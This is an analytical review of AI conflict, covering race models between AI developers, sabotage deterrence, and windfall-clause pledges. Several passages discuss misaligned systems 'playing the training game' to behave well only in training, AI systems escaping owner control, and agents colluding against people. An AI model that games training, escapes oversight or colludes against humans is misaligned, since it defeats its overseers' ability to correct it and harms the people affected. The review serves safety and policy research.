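The answer depends heavily on how much worse than extinction a future could be. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that unaligned AGI will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe from conflict is 2%. Conflict then has the larger expected loss only if its catastrophes are on average more than five times as bad as those from unaligned AGI. Someone who fears vast suffering may well believe they are, but that belief is inconsistent with considering all existential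 catastrophes about equally bad.

Funders disagree about priorities too. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, works on conflict, AI welfare, and catastrophic misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, which describes a fund that has made more than 570 grants, names misuse, accidents and loss of control as serious risks. Conflict between AI systems is at most one of the "other problems" it mentions. These priorities are an imperfect guide to the size of each danger, because a funder may reasonably choose a smaller problem that few others work on.

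The case for ranking conflict first doesn't rest on any expert survey that compares it with the other dangers. A useful survey would ask the same people how likely and how harmful they expect each danger to be. It would also have to account for overlap between the dangers, since a war started by a system that had escaped its owner would count as both conflict and loss of control.

### When work on conflict would make a difference

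Research on conflict could be worth funding even if conflict isn't the most dangerous coordination failure, provided the research achieves something that other work on AI wouldn't. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is the last of three posts in which Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examine when that would be true. They consider technical work on AI systems but not governance.

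In their analysis, technical work on conflict makes a difference only if capable systems would sometimes fight even though fighting destroys things of value, and if alignment is either insufficient to prevent such fights or unnecessary for reducing them.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* judges whether a conflict was costly by its outcome. In the earlier example where A makes B a single offer, A's low offer was a reasonable gamble. But if B turns out to be strong, the resulting war is still costly, because it gives A 20 and B 60, while a settlement of 35 and 65 would have been better for both.

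**Systems that don't mind fighting.** Capable systems could fight because conflict doesn't leave them worse off by their own values, even if it harms people. Spite could cause this. In the first bargaining example, both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 70 to fighting. If each side dislikes a unit of gain for the other as much as it values a unit for itself, the range shrinks to a single point, 60 for A. If both are more spiteful than that, there is no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Better negotiating skills wouldn't help, because the two systems would understand the situation perfectly and still want to fight.

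**Systems that can't avoid fighting.** Systems might also be capable enough to wage a costly war but unable to avoid it. If they could prove what they know and bind themselves to keep their promises, private information and commitment problems would no longer cause wars. Dafoe coined "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

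Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give two reasons why systems may lack these abilities when they need them. Early on, while several systems are gaining power quickly, adopting the technology that makes cooperation possible may be too risky. For example, a company that opened its system to a rival's inspectors might reveal how to attack it. There may also be basic computational limits on what a complex system can prove about itself. Even a perfect ability to prove things and make binding promises wouldn't remove spite or stop two systems from making incompatible demands.

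**Where alignment falls short.** An aligned system could in principle consult its overseers before any decision that risked war. The posts therefore ask how it could still end up in an "unendorsed" conflict, one that results from decisions that none of the human principals would approve of after proper reflection. They describe three ways:

- Developers may lock in a design that can't solve problems of information and commitment.
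- The systems may gradually distort what their overseers want, without anyone intending it.
- A catastrophe may leave the overseers unable to intervene while the systems act on a mistaken idea of their wishes.

A system could get its overseers' wishes wrong by treating their mistakes as real preferences. For example, people in negotiations often assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, a bias called the fixed-pie error. A system that learned this bias might reject deals its owner would have welcomed.

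The posts focus on unendorsed conflict, so they leave out cases where a leader orders a clearly unjustified attack and an obedient system carries it out. This limit is sensible for a study of technical work, because better system design does little to stop a leader who wants war, but it means the posts cover only part of the danger from conflict between owners.

Some work on conflict might be useful even if alignment fails. A misaligned system may start "playing the training game", which means behaving well because it understands that it is in training. After that, its developers have little influence over its goals. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that rough changes to the training data before that point could still make the system less spiteful or less risk-seeking. It might still take power from humans, but it would be less likely to cause something worse than extinction by starting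 a war with other systems.

The posts tentatively favour research on how aligned systems should bargain, so that they don't lock in disastrous decisions, and on how systems come to want conflict. They make a good case that this research wouldn't simply duplicate work on alignment, but they assume that the expected losses from conflict are large enough to matter. Their authors expect most disagreement to be about how likely each scenario is and how much alignment work would achieve anyway. They also think the case is stronger for people who prioritise preventing extreme suffering.

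### Conflict among the failures of many agents

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete. Miscoordination occurs between agents with the same goal, and conflict occurs between agents with different goals. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people want them to compete.

They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

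| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Agents use private information to deceive, or fail to reach a deal because of it |
| **Network effects** | An error spreads from agent to agent, or many similar agents fail in the same way |
| **Selection pressures** | Competition or human training data gives agents harmful dispositions |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to one another in a loop that nobody can predict |
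| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make believable promises, or bind themselves to threats or by mistake |
| **Emergent agency** | A group develops goals or abilities that no single member has |
| **Multi-agent security** | Swarms of agents attack together, or one breach leads to others |

The same factor can cause different failures. Private information, for example, can make two allies get in each other's way or two enemies go to war. Private information and commitment problems are familiar from the theory of war, and selection pressures could produce the spiteful systems that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni worry about. Destabilising dynamics add a danger that bargaining theory mostly leaves out. If two automated defence systems respond to each other faster than people can step in, a "flash war" could begin without anyone deciding that fighting was better than a settlement.

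The taxonomy doesn't show which failure is most dangerous. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that arises in essentially the same way with a single AI system, including alignment itself, so we can't use their report to compare conflict with loss of control. They argue that researchers have underestimated and neglected multi-agent risks. That is a reason to spend more on them, though a neglected risk can still be smaller than a well-studied one.

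Collusion also complicates the case for reducing conflict. If systems become better at making binding agreements with each other, they may fight less but find it easier to act together against people. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni mention this downside but leave it to others to estimate its size.

### Other dangers that could rank first

A single powerful system that escapes its owner's control can cause a catastrophe, whereas a war between systems requires at least two powerful parties that fail to agree. Loss of control would also make conflict harder to prevent, since a treaty between two owners would do little if neither controlled its system.

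Loss of control isn't always a coordination failure. It is one when companies all skip safety tests because each fears falling behind, but a company that misjudges its own system may have made the mistake entirely by itself. One could leave mistakes of that kind out of the comparison, but then "most dangerous coordination failure" would no longer mean "most dangerous outcome of AI", and most people deciding what to work on care about the second.

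*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* casts doubt on both loss of control and conflict as likely catastrophes. It argues that powerful agents with opposed goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another, and that there is no reason to expect humans and AGI to be different. This is a good reason not to treat opposed goals as proof of a coming war. But many of the paper's examples come from the natural world, and animals don't have weapons that could destroy both sides, nor does their relative power often change within months. Even if peace is the usual outcome, a single exception could be catastrophic.

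**Accidents from racing.** Racing fits the definition of a collective action problem better than war does, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that races have received much of the attention in research on collective action and AI. Companies that compete are tempted to cut corners even if none of them wants to hurt anyone, whereas war usually requires a dispute and a breakdown in talks. Racing can also make both loss of control and war more likely, so reducing it might do more good than addressing any one of its consequences. However, companies and regulators can learn from small accidents, while a war between very powerful systems might leave nobody able to learn from it.

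Owners can avoid war and still concentrate power in a way that is terrible for everyone else. Suppose two companies control nearly all advanced AI and peacefully divide the world's resources 60 to 40. They have solved their bargaining problem, but billions of people who had no part in the negotiations get nothing. Research that only helps owners reach agreements could even make such a deal easier. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats power concentration as a related subject but leaves it outside the scope of its 2026 call. That is reasonable for a focused grant programme, but a ranking of coordination failures based only on fights would miss a large part of what could go wrong.

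If one system gains overwhelming power, no rival will be able to fight it. In a simple model by Torges, two developers have to settle on compatible systems. They are almost certain to agree only if one is clearly ahead, because the other can then adapt to the leader's choice. But a developer with that large a lead may be able to dominate everyone anyway. In a close race, neither developer sees the other's choice in time to adapt, and they may lock in incompatible systems.

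Developers could also avoid conflict deliberately by building one joint system. Torges thinks this is better from an altruistic point of view, but sees at least weak reasons for the developers themselves to prefer separate, compatible systems. A joint system would make any mistake in its design more consequential, and its owners would hold enormous power over everyone else.

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, suggests that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one, especially if lasting conflict between them is unlikely. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. If several did fight, humanity could be harmed as a bystander. So even if conflict is a serious danger, having only one superintelligence may be more dangerous.

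The case for ranking conflict as the most dangerous coordination failure is strongest if owners keep control of their AI systems and several stay powerful, with none far ahead. If alignment fails early, loss of control may do its damage before rival owners have anything to fight over. If one owner wins outright, the main question is how that owner treats everyone else. People who agree about how rivals would behave may therefore still rank conflict differently, only because they expect different scenarios.

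## Races between owners, and when a race could turn into an attack

In most formal models of AI races, the parties can only speed up or slow down, and the danger is an accident that harms them all. The models are still relevant to conflict because they show how hard the parties may push to win and how much losing would harm them. A party that expects to lose nearly everything has a reason to stop its rival by force.

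### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. This means a team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

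If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead in capability over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%.

If the leader chose a safety level above 0.25, the second team would do better by lowering its own safety enough to win. For example, if the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. When the leader's safety level is 0.25, both options are worth 0.05 to the second team, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to win.

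Halving enmity to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk.

The model's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and a 67% chance if every team knows them all. A leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks. But the teams choose only once, so they can't reward a rival for being careful.

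### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that rivals could rationally deploy an AI even if they expect to lose by it. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe. The first side to deploy it gives up 10 to do so and gains 60 if it is safe, but each side loses 100 if it causes a disaster. The side that deploys expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The other side expects −50, because it shares the risk of disaster with no chance of the gain, so each would rather be the one that deploys.

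Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 20 to 120 in the example. A prize below 20 doesn't cover the cost of deployment, and one above 120 makes deployment worthwhile even after counting the risk.

If each side lost 200 in a disaster instead, the leader would expect −80 and the other side −100. Going first would still be better by 20, because the greater loss is the same for both. The suicide region would grow, since its upper end would rise from 120 to 220.

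The pressure is even stronger if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a company gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. It believes that going first reduces everyone's risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to the company. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the company would deploy for any prize, however small. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster serving as a warning might even speed up the race.

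The argument assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys. If neither deployed, both would get 0, far better than −30 or −50. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, covers the earlier stage, when rivals can still decide whether to race. Mutual restraint can be stable at that stage if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. So Tan's result applies to rivals who have given up on influencing each other, and danger may still deter others.

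A penalty that only the deploying side pays would affect the leader's decision. Tan calculates that it would have to be twice the harm the disaster does to one side, or 200 in the original example, for the leader to fully account for the harm to both. A penalty of 100 would be enough to prevent deployments from which the leader itself expects to lose. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still make early deployment less attractive, as would sharing the prize.

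### Restraint between rivals who can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other's progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than the companies can advance. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard never falls, and may rise, as the leading company gets further above the threshold. Until a disaster, each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

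The companies can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the top speed is 1 and the threshold rises at 0.5. A company's profit grows at twice its own rate of progress minus its rival's rate.

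| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Only racing |
| **0.5 to 1** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 1** | Only pacing |

If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 0.5 of capability per unit of time, and profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 does not outweigh this gain. If only one company slowed down, it would give up 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a company whose rival is racing keeps racing too until the hazard exceeds 1.

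Between the two limits, the companies face a problem much like the Stag Hunt. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each company gets 0.40 relative to initial profits if both pace, and about 0.345 if both race. But a company with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it would rather race too.

Greater danger favours restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's it makes no difference to the decision to deploy. In this model, a company can avoid danger by slowing down, and its rival may slow down in response. Faster safety research and more patience also favour restraint. But the companies could still get stuck in a race even if safety research advanced almost as fast as they can.

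Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. AI companies often have internal models more advanced than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

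With the same growth rates and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and almost 0.417 if the rival takes very long to notice. Keeping to the agreed pace is worth 0.40, so cheating is the better choice once the delay exceeds about 0.6 of the model's time units. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the companies race even if each would notice the other's cheating at once. If it is above 1, they keep to the agreed pace however long the delay.

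Independent evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but the teams in their older model learn only how close the competition is. Here each company can also find out whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace, and respond. Tan expects verification to help early on but cause a sprint near the end, when a side that is behind learns that its rival is about to deploy. This doesn't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the race has no finish line. The companies in their model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which real companies would probably dispute.

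### What a common speed limit could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. It models a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

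| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **No prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the competition so that the model would produce that figure. The model can therefore show what would follow if companies raced this hard, but not that they will. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

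Delay helps in the model because safety knowledge keeps accumulating while capability research slows down. Without that learning, delay would only expose everyone to the danger for longer, and the racing companies would not slow down, nor would a common rule make them do so.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by about 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the better odds of winning the prize by arriving sooner. Under a common rule, all the companies arrive together, so only the 0.25 points for impatience remain.

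If a single company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it applied to all three. Competition also gets fiercer with more companies. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed, but that it could still make the race safer. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies would also devote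 more to capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that audits don't affect the choice of speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators could slow a race by revealing hidden progress to rivals, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Gan also finds that companies would slow down even without a speed limit if they all published their capability research immediately, since none could then get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would get the same research.

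### When a state might pause for its own sake

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In its model, two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing, which carries none. A state values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of C. In the harshest version, it gets 0 if its rival wins safely.

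If the states are equally capable, each has a 50% chance of winning when both pause. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Under the paper's formulas, and with little uncertainty about whether the technology is feasible, a state gains by breaking a mutual pause if C is below about 1.6. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, but each would still race if it expected the other to. Above about 8.9, a state does best to pause whatever its rival does. Both thresholds are lower when there is more uncertainty about the technology or when the winner's advantage is smaller.

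A state that is far ahead can pause more easily than one that is behind. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning at equal effort and C is 2, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The rival prefers to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

The model's assumptions favor a moratorium, because when both states pause, one still ends up with a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. A pause that only postponed the same risk would be worth much less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two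 of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### From racing to attacking

None of these models includes the option of attacking a rival. Adding that option to Tan's example shows how a race could turn into a conflict. When each side loses 100 in a disaster, the side that doesn't deploy expects a payoff of −50. If it is too far behind to deploy first, its only other choice may be to sabotage the leader. If sabotage lowers its payoff by 15 and works half the time, it expects −15 − 25 = −40, which is better than the −50 it expects from waiting.

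In Tan's model, the danger of AI doesn't deter deployment, but it does give the other side more reason to attack. If each side loses 200 in a disaster, waiting is worth −100 and sabotage −65, so the advantage of attacking rises from 10 to 35. Fear of losing the race can have the same effect even without the risk of an accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with an enmity of 1 that can't catch up gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by attacking except the effort.

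Both sides would do better if the leader held back and the other side left it alone. But as in the earlier example of a rapid shift in power, the leader may soon be strong enough to break any promise it makes now. A race makes this worse by speeding up the shift. It also creates a deadline for attacking, since an attack on a data centre may be useless once the leader has a working system and copies of it elsewhere.

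Secrecy can lead states to attack rivals that were not about to deploy. With the original numbers, a state loses 15 by sabotaging a rival, but avoids a loss of 25 if the rival is about to deploy. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile once imminent deployment seems more than 60% likely. A state that acted at 61% would attack unnecessarily in 39% of such cases.

The case for a preventive attack is weaker if winning the race doesn't bring lasting dominance. Roussel and colleagues cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who dispute that it would. A state that expects to catch up within a year or two has much less reason to risk a war, and may prefer to race harder or steal the leader's technology. The race models support the claim that a motive for attack could arise, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to act on it.

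### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of an attack might also prevent a race. According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) outlines how the United States and China could sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project has outlined a similar arrangement.

Tan contrasts the AI race, in which waiting protects nobody, with nuclear deterrence, in which a side that doesn't attack can expect to survive and an attacker must fear retaliation. A credible threat of sabotage would address this gap in the incentives by penalizing only the side that rushes ahead, much like the penalty for unsafe deployment.

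The more the leader hopes to gain, the stronger the threat must be. If the prize in Tan's example is 150 instead of 60, the leader expects a gain of 15 from deploying. If successful sabotage would stop the deployment and leave the leader with a loss of 40, the threat deters the leader only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 27%. To sabotage the deployment, the rival must notice the rush in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If each of these is 60% likely given the ones before, the overall chance is 22%, which is too low to deter the leader. At 70% each, it rises to 34%, which is enough.

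**Detection.** A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what it is used for. In Gan's model, companies can use the same chips to serve customers or speed up research, and how they divide the chips determines whether there is a race or near-complete restraint. A rival that only counts chips can't tell which is happening. It would need spies or inspectors, and a delay in their reports would weaken deterrence, just as it weakens agreed pacing.

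**Credibility.** In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a cheat by racing. Where racing and pacing are both possible, this threat is believable because racing is then their best response. Sabotage can hurt a leader too far ahead to fear a race, but carrying out the threat may be against the attacker's interest. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 100, sabotage was better than waiting by only 10. A 20% chance of retaliation that made the attacker lose 100 would lower its expected payoff by 20, so a rational rival would not attack, and a leader that worked this out could ignore the threat.

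A state that is behind in the race could make its threat to sabotage the leader's training run more believable by committing itself to attack automatically, like the driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel. But then a false alarm could start a war that neither side wanted. The leader could also commit itself to retaliate, which would start a commitment race, with each side trying to commit first. Escalation would be less likely if the sabotage only delayed the training run and harmed no people, but the threat of such a mild attack would also deter the leader less.

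Mutual threats also give both sides reasons to protect their data centres. If the side that attacks first can stop the other from responding, a crisis could push both to strike early. Hardened or dispersed sites would reduce that pressure, because each side could wait and still respond. But they would make it harder for a rival to see what is happening there, and easier for the side in the lead to rush ahead without fear of sabotage.

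## How shared money could change the incentives

Shared money makes losing less terrible, so the side that is behind has less reason to cut corners or attack the leader. A threat of sabotage instead makes rushing ahead less attractive. The shared money can go to good causes, to the rival, or into a project that both sides own. Each arrangement relies on someone keeping a promise after the balance of power has changed.

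### What a windfall clause would cost

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a clause for profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Companies would sign it before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The rates would work like those of an income tax, with brackets based on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

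| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | 0% |
| **0.1% to 1%** | 1% |
| **1% to 10%** | 20% |
| **Above 10%** | 50% |

A company that made $5 trillion in profit when gross world product was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10%. Even if its profits equalled gross world product, it would owe only about 47% of them.

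The promise costs a company little now because it will probably never take effect. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and would then owe the same donation every year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the promise costs about $650 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. They argue that American company law would allow such a promise, because courts judge these decisions by what the directors could expect at the time. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year, but the options later earned him over $5.3 billion.

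O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause mainly to reduce inequality and protect people who lose their jobs to automation. They didn't design it to slow a race. The donations would not go to the winner's rivals, so they would give a rival less reason to race only if it values what the money pays for.

### How a pledge weakens the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Under the clause, companies pledge that the winner will donate a share, τ, of the prize. The paper also adds donation enmity, e(d), which measures how much a company dislikes seeing the money donated. When e(d) is 0, the company considers a donation as good as keeping the money, and when it is 1, as bad as a disaster.

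Take the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, where the leader's safety was 0.25, and suppose donation enmity is 0.4. A company values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0.2 and a donation of the whole prize at 0.6. If the winner has pledged half the prize and its AI works, the payoffs are:

- Winner: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
- Loser: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

With the clause, a company that loses gets 50% less than it would by winning, compared with 80% less without it. Effective enmity therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the leader's safety rises to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. After allowing for the risk of disaster, the winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the loser's is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 without the clause.

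In general, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e, because a company values the donation equally whoever makes it. Winning itself is worth 1 − τe(d). Effective enmity is the gap divided by the value of winning:

effective enmity = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τe(d))

| Pledge | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
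| **10%** | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| **50%** | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| **83%** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| **100%** | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As the pledge grows, safety rises slowly at first and then very fast. At a pledge of about 83%, effective enmity falls to the size of the lead, so the leader can choose full safety. This is the best pledge for the leader, since a larger one would give away more money without increasing safety.

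The schedule proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues is closest to the 10% row, where the clause hardly changes behaviour. Bova and colleagues calculate large benefits only for much more generous pledges, but they argue that even a 100% pledge might seem reasonable to a company that thinks a windfall unlikely.

The effect of a pledge also depends on which causes it funds. If donation enmity were 0.6, a pledge of 30% would lower the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24, while one of 88% would raise it to 0.47. A company that disliked the causes this much would have no reason to try a small pledge first. Two rival states might easily dislike each other's causes, but Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than companies to later research.

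A higher payoff for the loser also weakens the motive to attack. Suppose sabotage would be worth 0.1 to the side that is behind. That is better than the 0.05 it expects without a clause but worse than the 0.16 it expects with a 50% pledge.

In the model, companies gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. But a leader with a lead of 0.8 or more can already be fully safe, and a 50% pledge would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.8 while raising the loser's from 0.2 to 0.4. Such a leader would gain from signing only if it feared an attack. The pledge would raise its expected payoff if it removed more than a 20% chance of an attack that left the leader with nothing.

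Tan's model of rivals who deploy at an expected loss also supports sharing the prize, but the split must be nearly equal. With the numbers used earlier for that model, the side that waits must receive about 45% of the prize to rule out deployment at an expected loss, whatever the prize is worth. If the harm from a disaster doubled, that share would rise to about 48%. Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to guarantee the side that waits a payoff. But a donation to good causes gives that side a payoff only to the extent that it cares about those causes, so direct payments to it would fit Tan's model better.

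### Would the winner pay?

Bova and colleagues call the clause "highly credible", meaning that companies wouldn't want to leave it during the race, though the leader may wish it had pledged less once companies learn who is ahead. In the example, a leader that had pledged 100% would prefer 83%, but it would rather keep the original clause than have none, because without it the race would become dangerous again.

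This reason to keep the promise disappears once the race is over, because the winner's AI has already worked and paying no longer makes the winner safer. Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the winner pays, though they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They add that companies have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves, but that incentive doesn't guarantee that one exists.

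Even a winner that respects the courts would have reason to look for a loophole. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike calculates that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape its obligation for that year. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, the company would owe much less than that, but it could still rationally spend about $1.7 trillion if gross world product were $268 trillion.

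*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what an English court could do if a company didn't pay. The court might award damages or order the company to keep its promise. Both remedies depend on the company obeying the court or the state being strong enough to force it to. O'Keefe and colleagues hope careful drafting and monitoring would close many loopholes, but concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks the law.

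Doubt about payment weakens the clause from the start. In Bova and colleagues' model, a 50% pledge with a one-in-five chance of being kept works like a 10% pledge that is certain to be kept, so the leader's safety is 0.27 instead of 0.40.

O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to owe small amounts as they approach windfall profits, partly to test whether the clause works. A missed payment at that stage would warn everyone while courts and governments could still respond. But a company that meant to break its promise later could afford the small payments, since the lowest rate is only 1%. O'Keefe observes in *Stable Agreements* that the prospect of a radical change in power is itself a reason to make agreements in advance. But such a change also puts the agreements under the most strain.

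The assumption that the prize can be divided also matters. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to be market share or economic power instead of money, but a winner can share profits much more easily than military superiority. If a state fears conquest more than lost income, a share of the profits would remove only a small part of its reason to race.

### Getting everyone to sign

Bova and colleagues suggest making the clause an assurance contract, so that a company owes money only if it earns a windfall and all its competitors have signed. This removes the danger of signing first, but it doesn't ensure that anyone signs. In the monitoring scheme that costs 10 and saves each of twenty states an expected loss of 1, each state could pledge 0.5, payable only if all twenty pledge. If the other nineteen pledge, the last state gains 0.5 by pledging and nothing by refusing. But if a state expects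 another to refuse, it has nothing to gain by pledging, so all twenty may refuse. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) describes the same problem in ordinary crowdfunding, where good projects can fail because people expect others not to contribute.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the scheme fails. With a bonus of 0.1, a state that signs gets 0.1 if another state refuses and 0.5 if all sign, while a state that stays out gets nothing. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do. The sponsor pays no bonuses if all twenty sign, and at most 1.9 in total if a single state refuses. A philanthropic funder could sponsor such a contract between AI companies, and would risk its money only if the contract failed.

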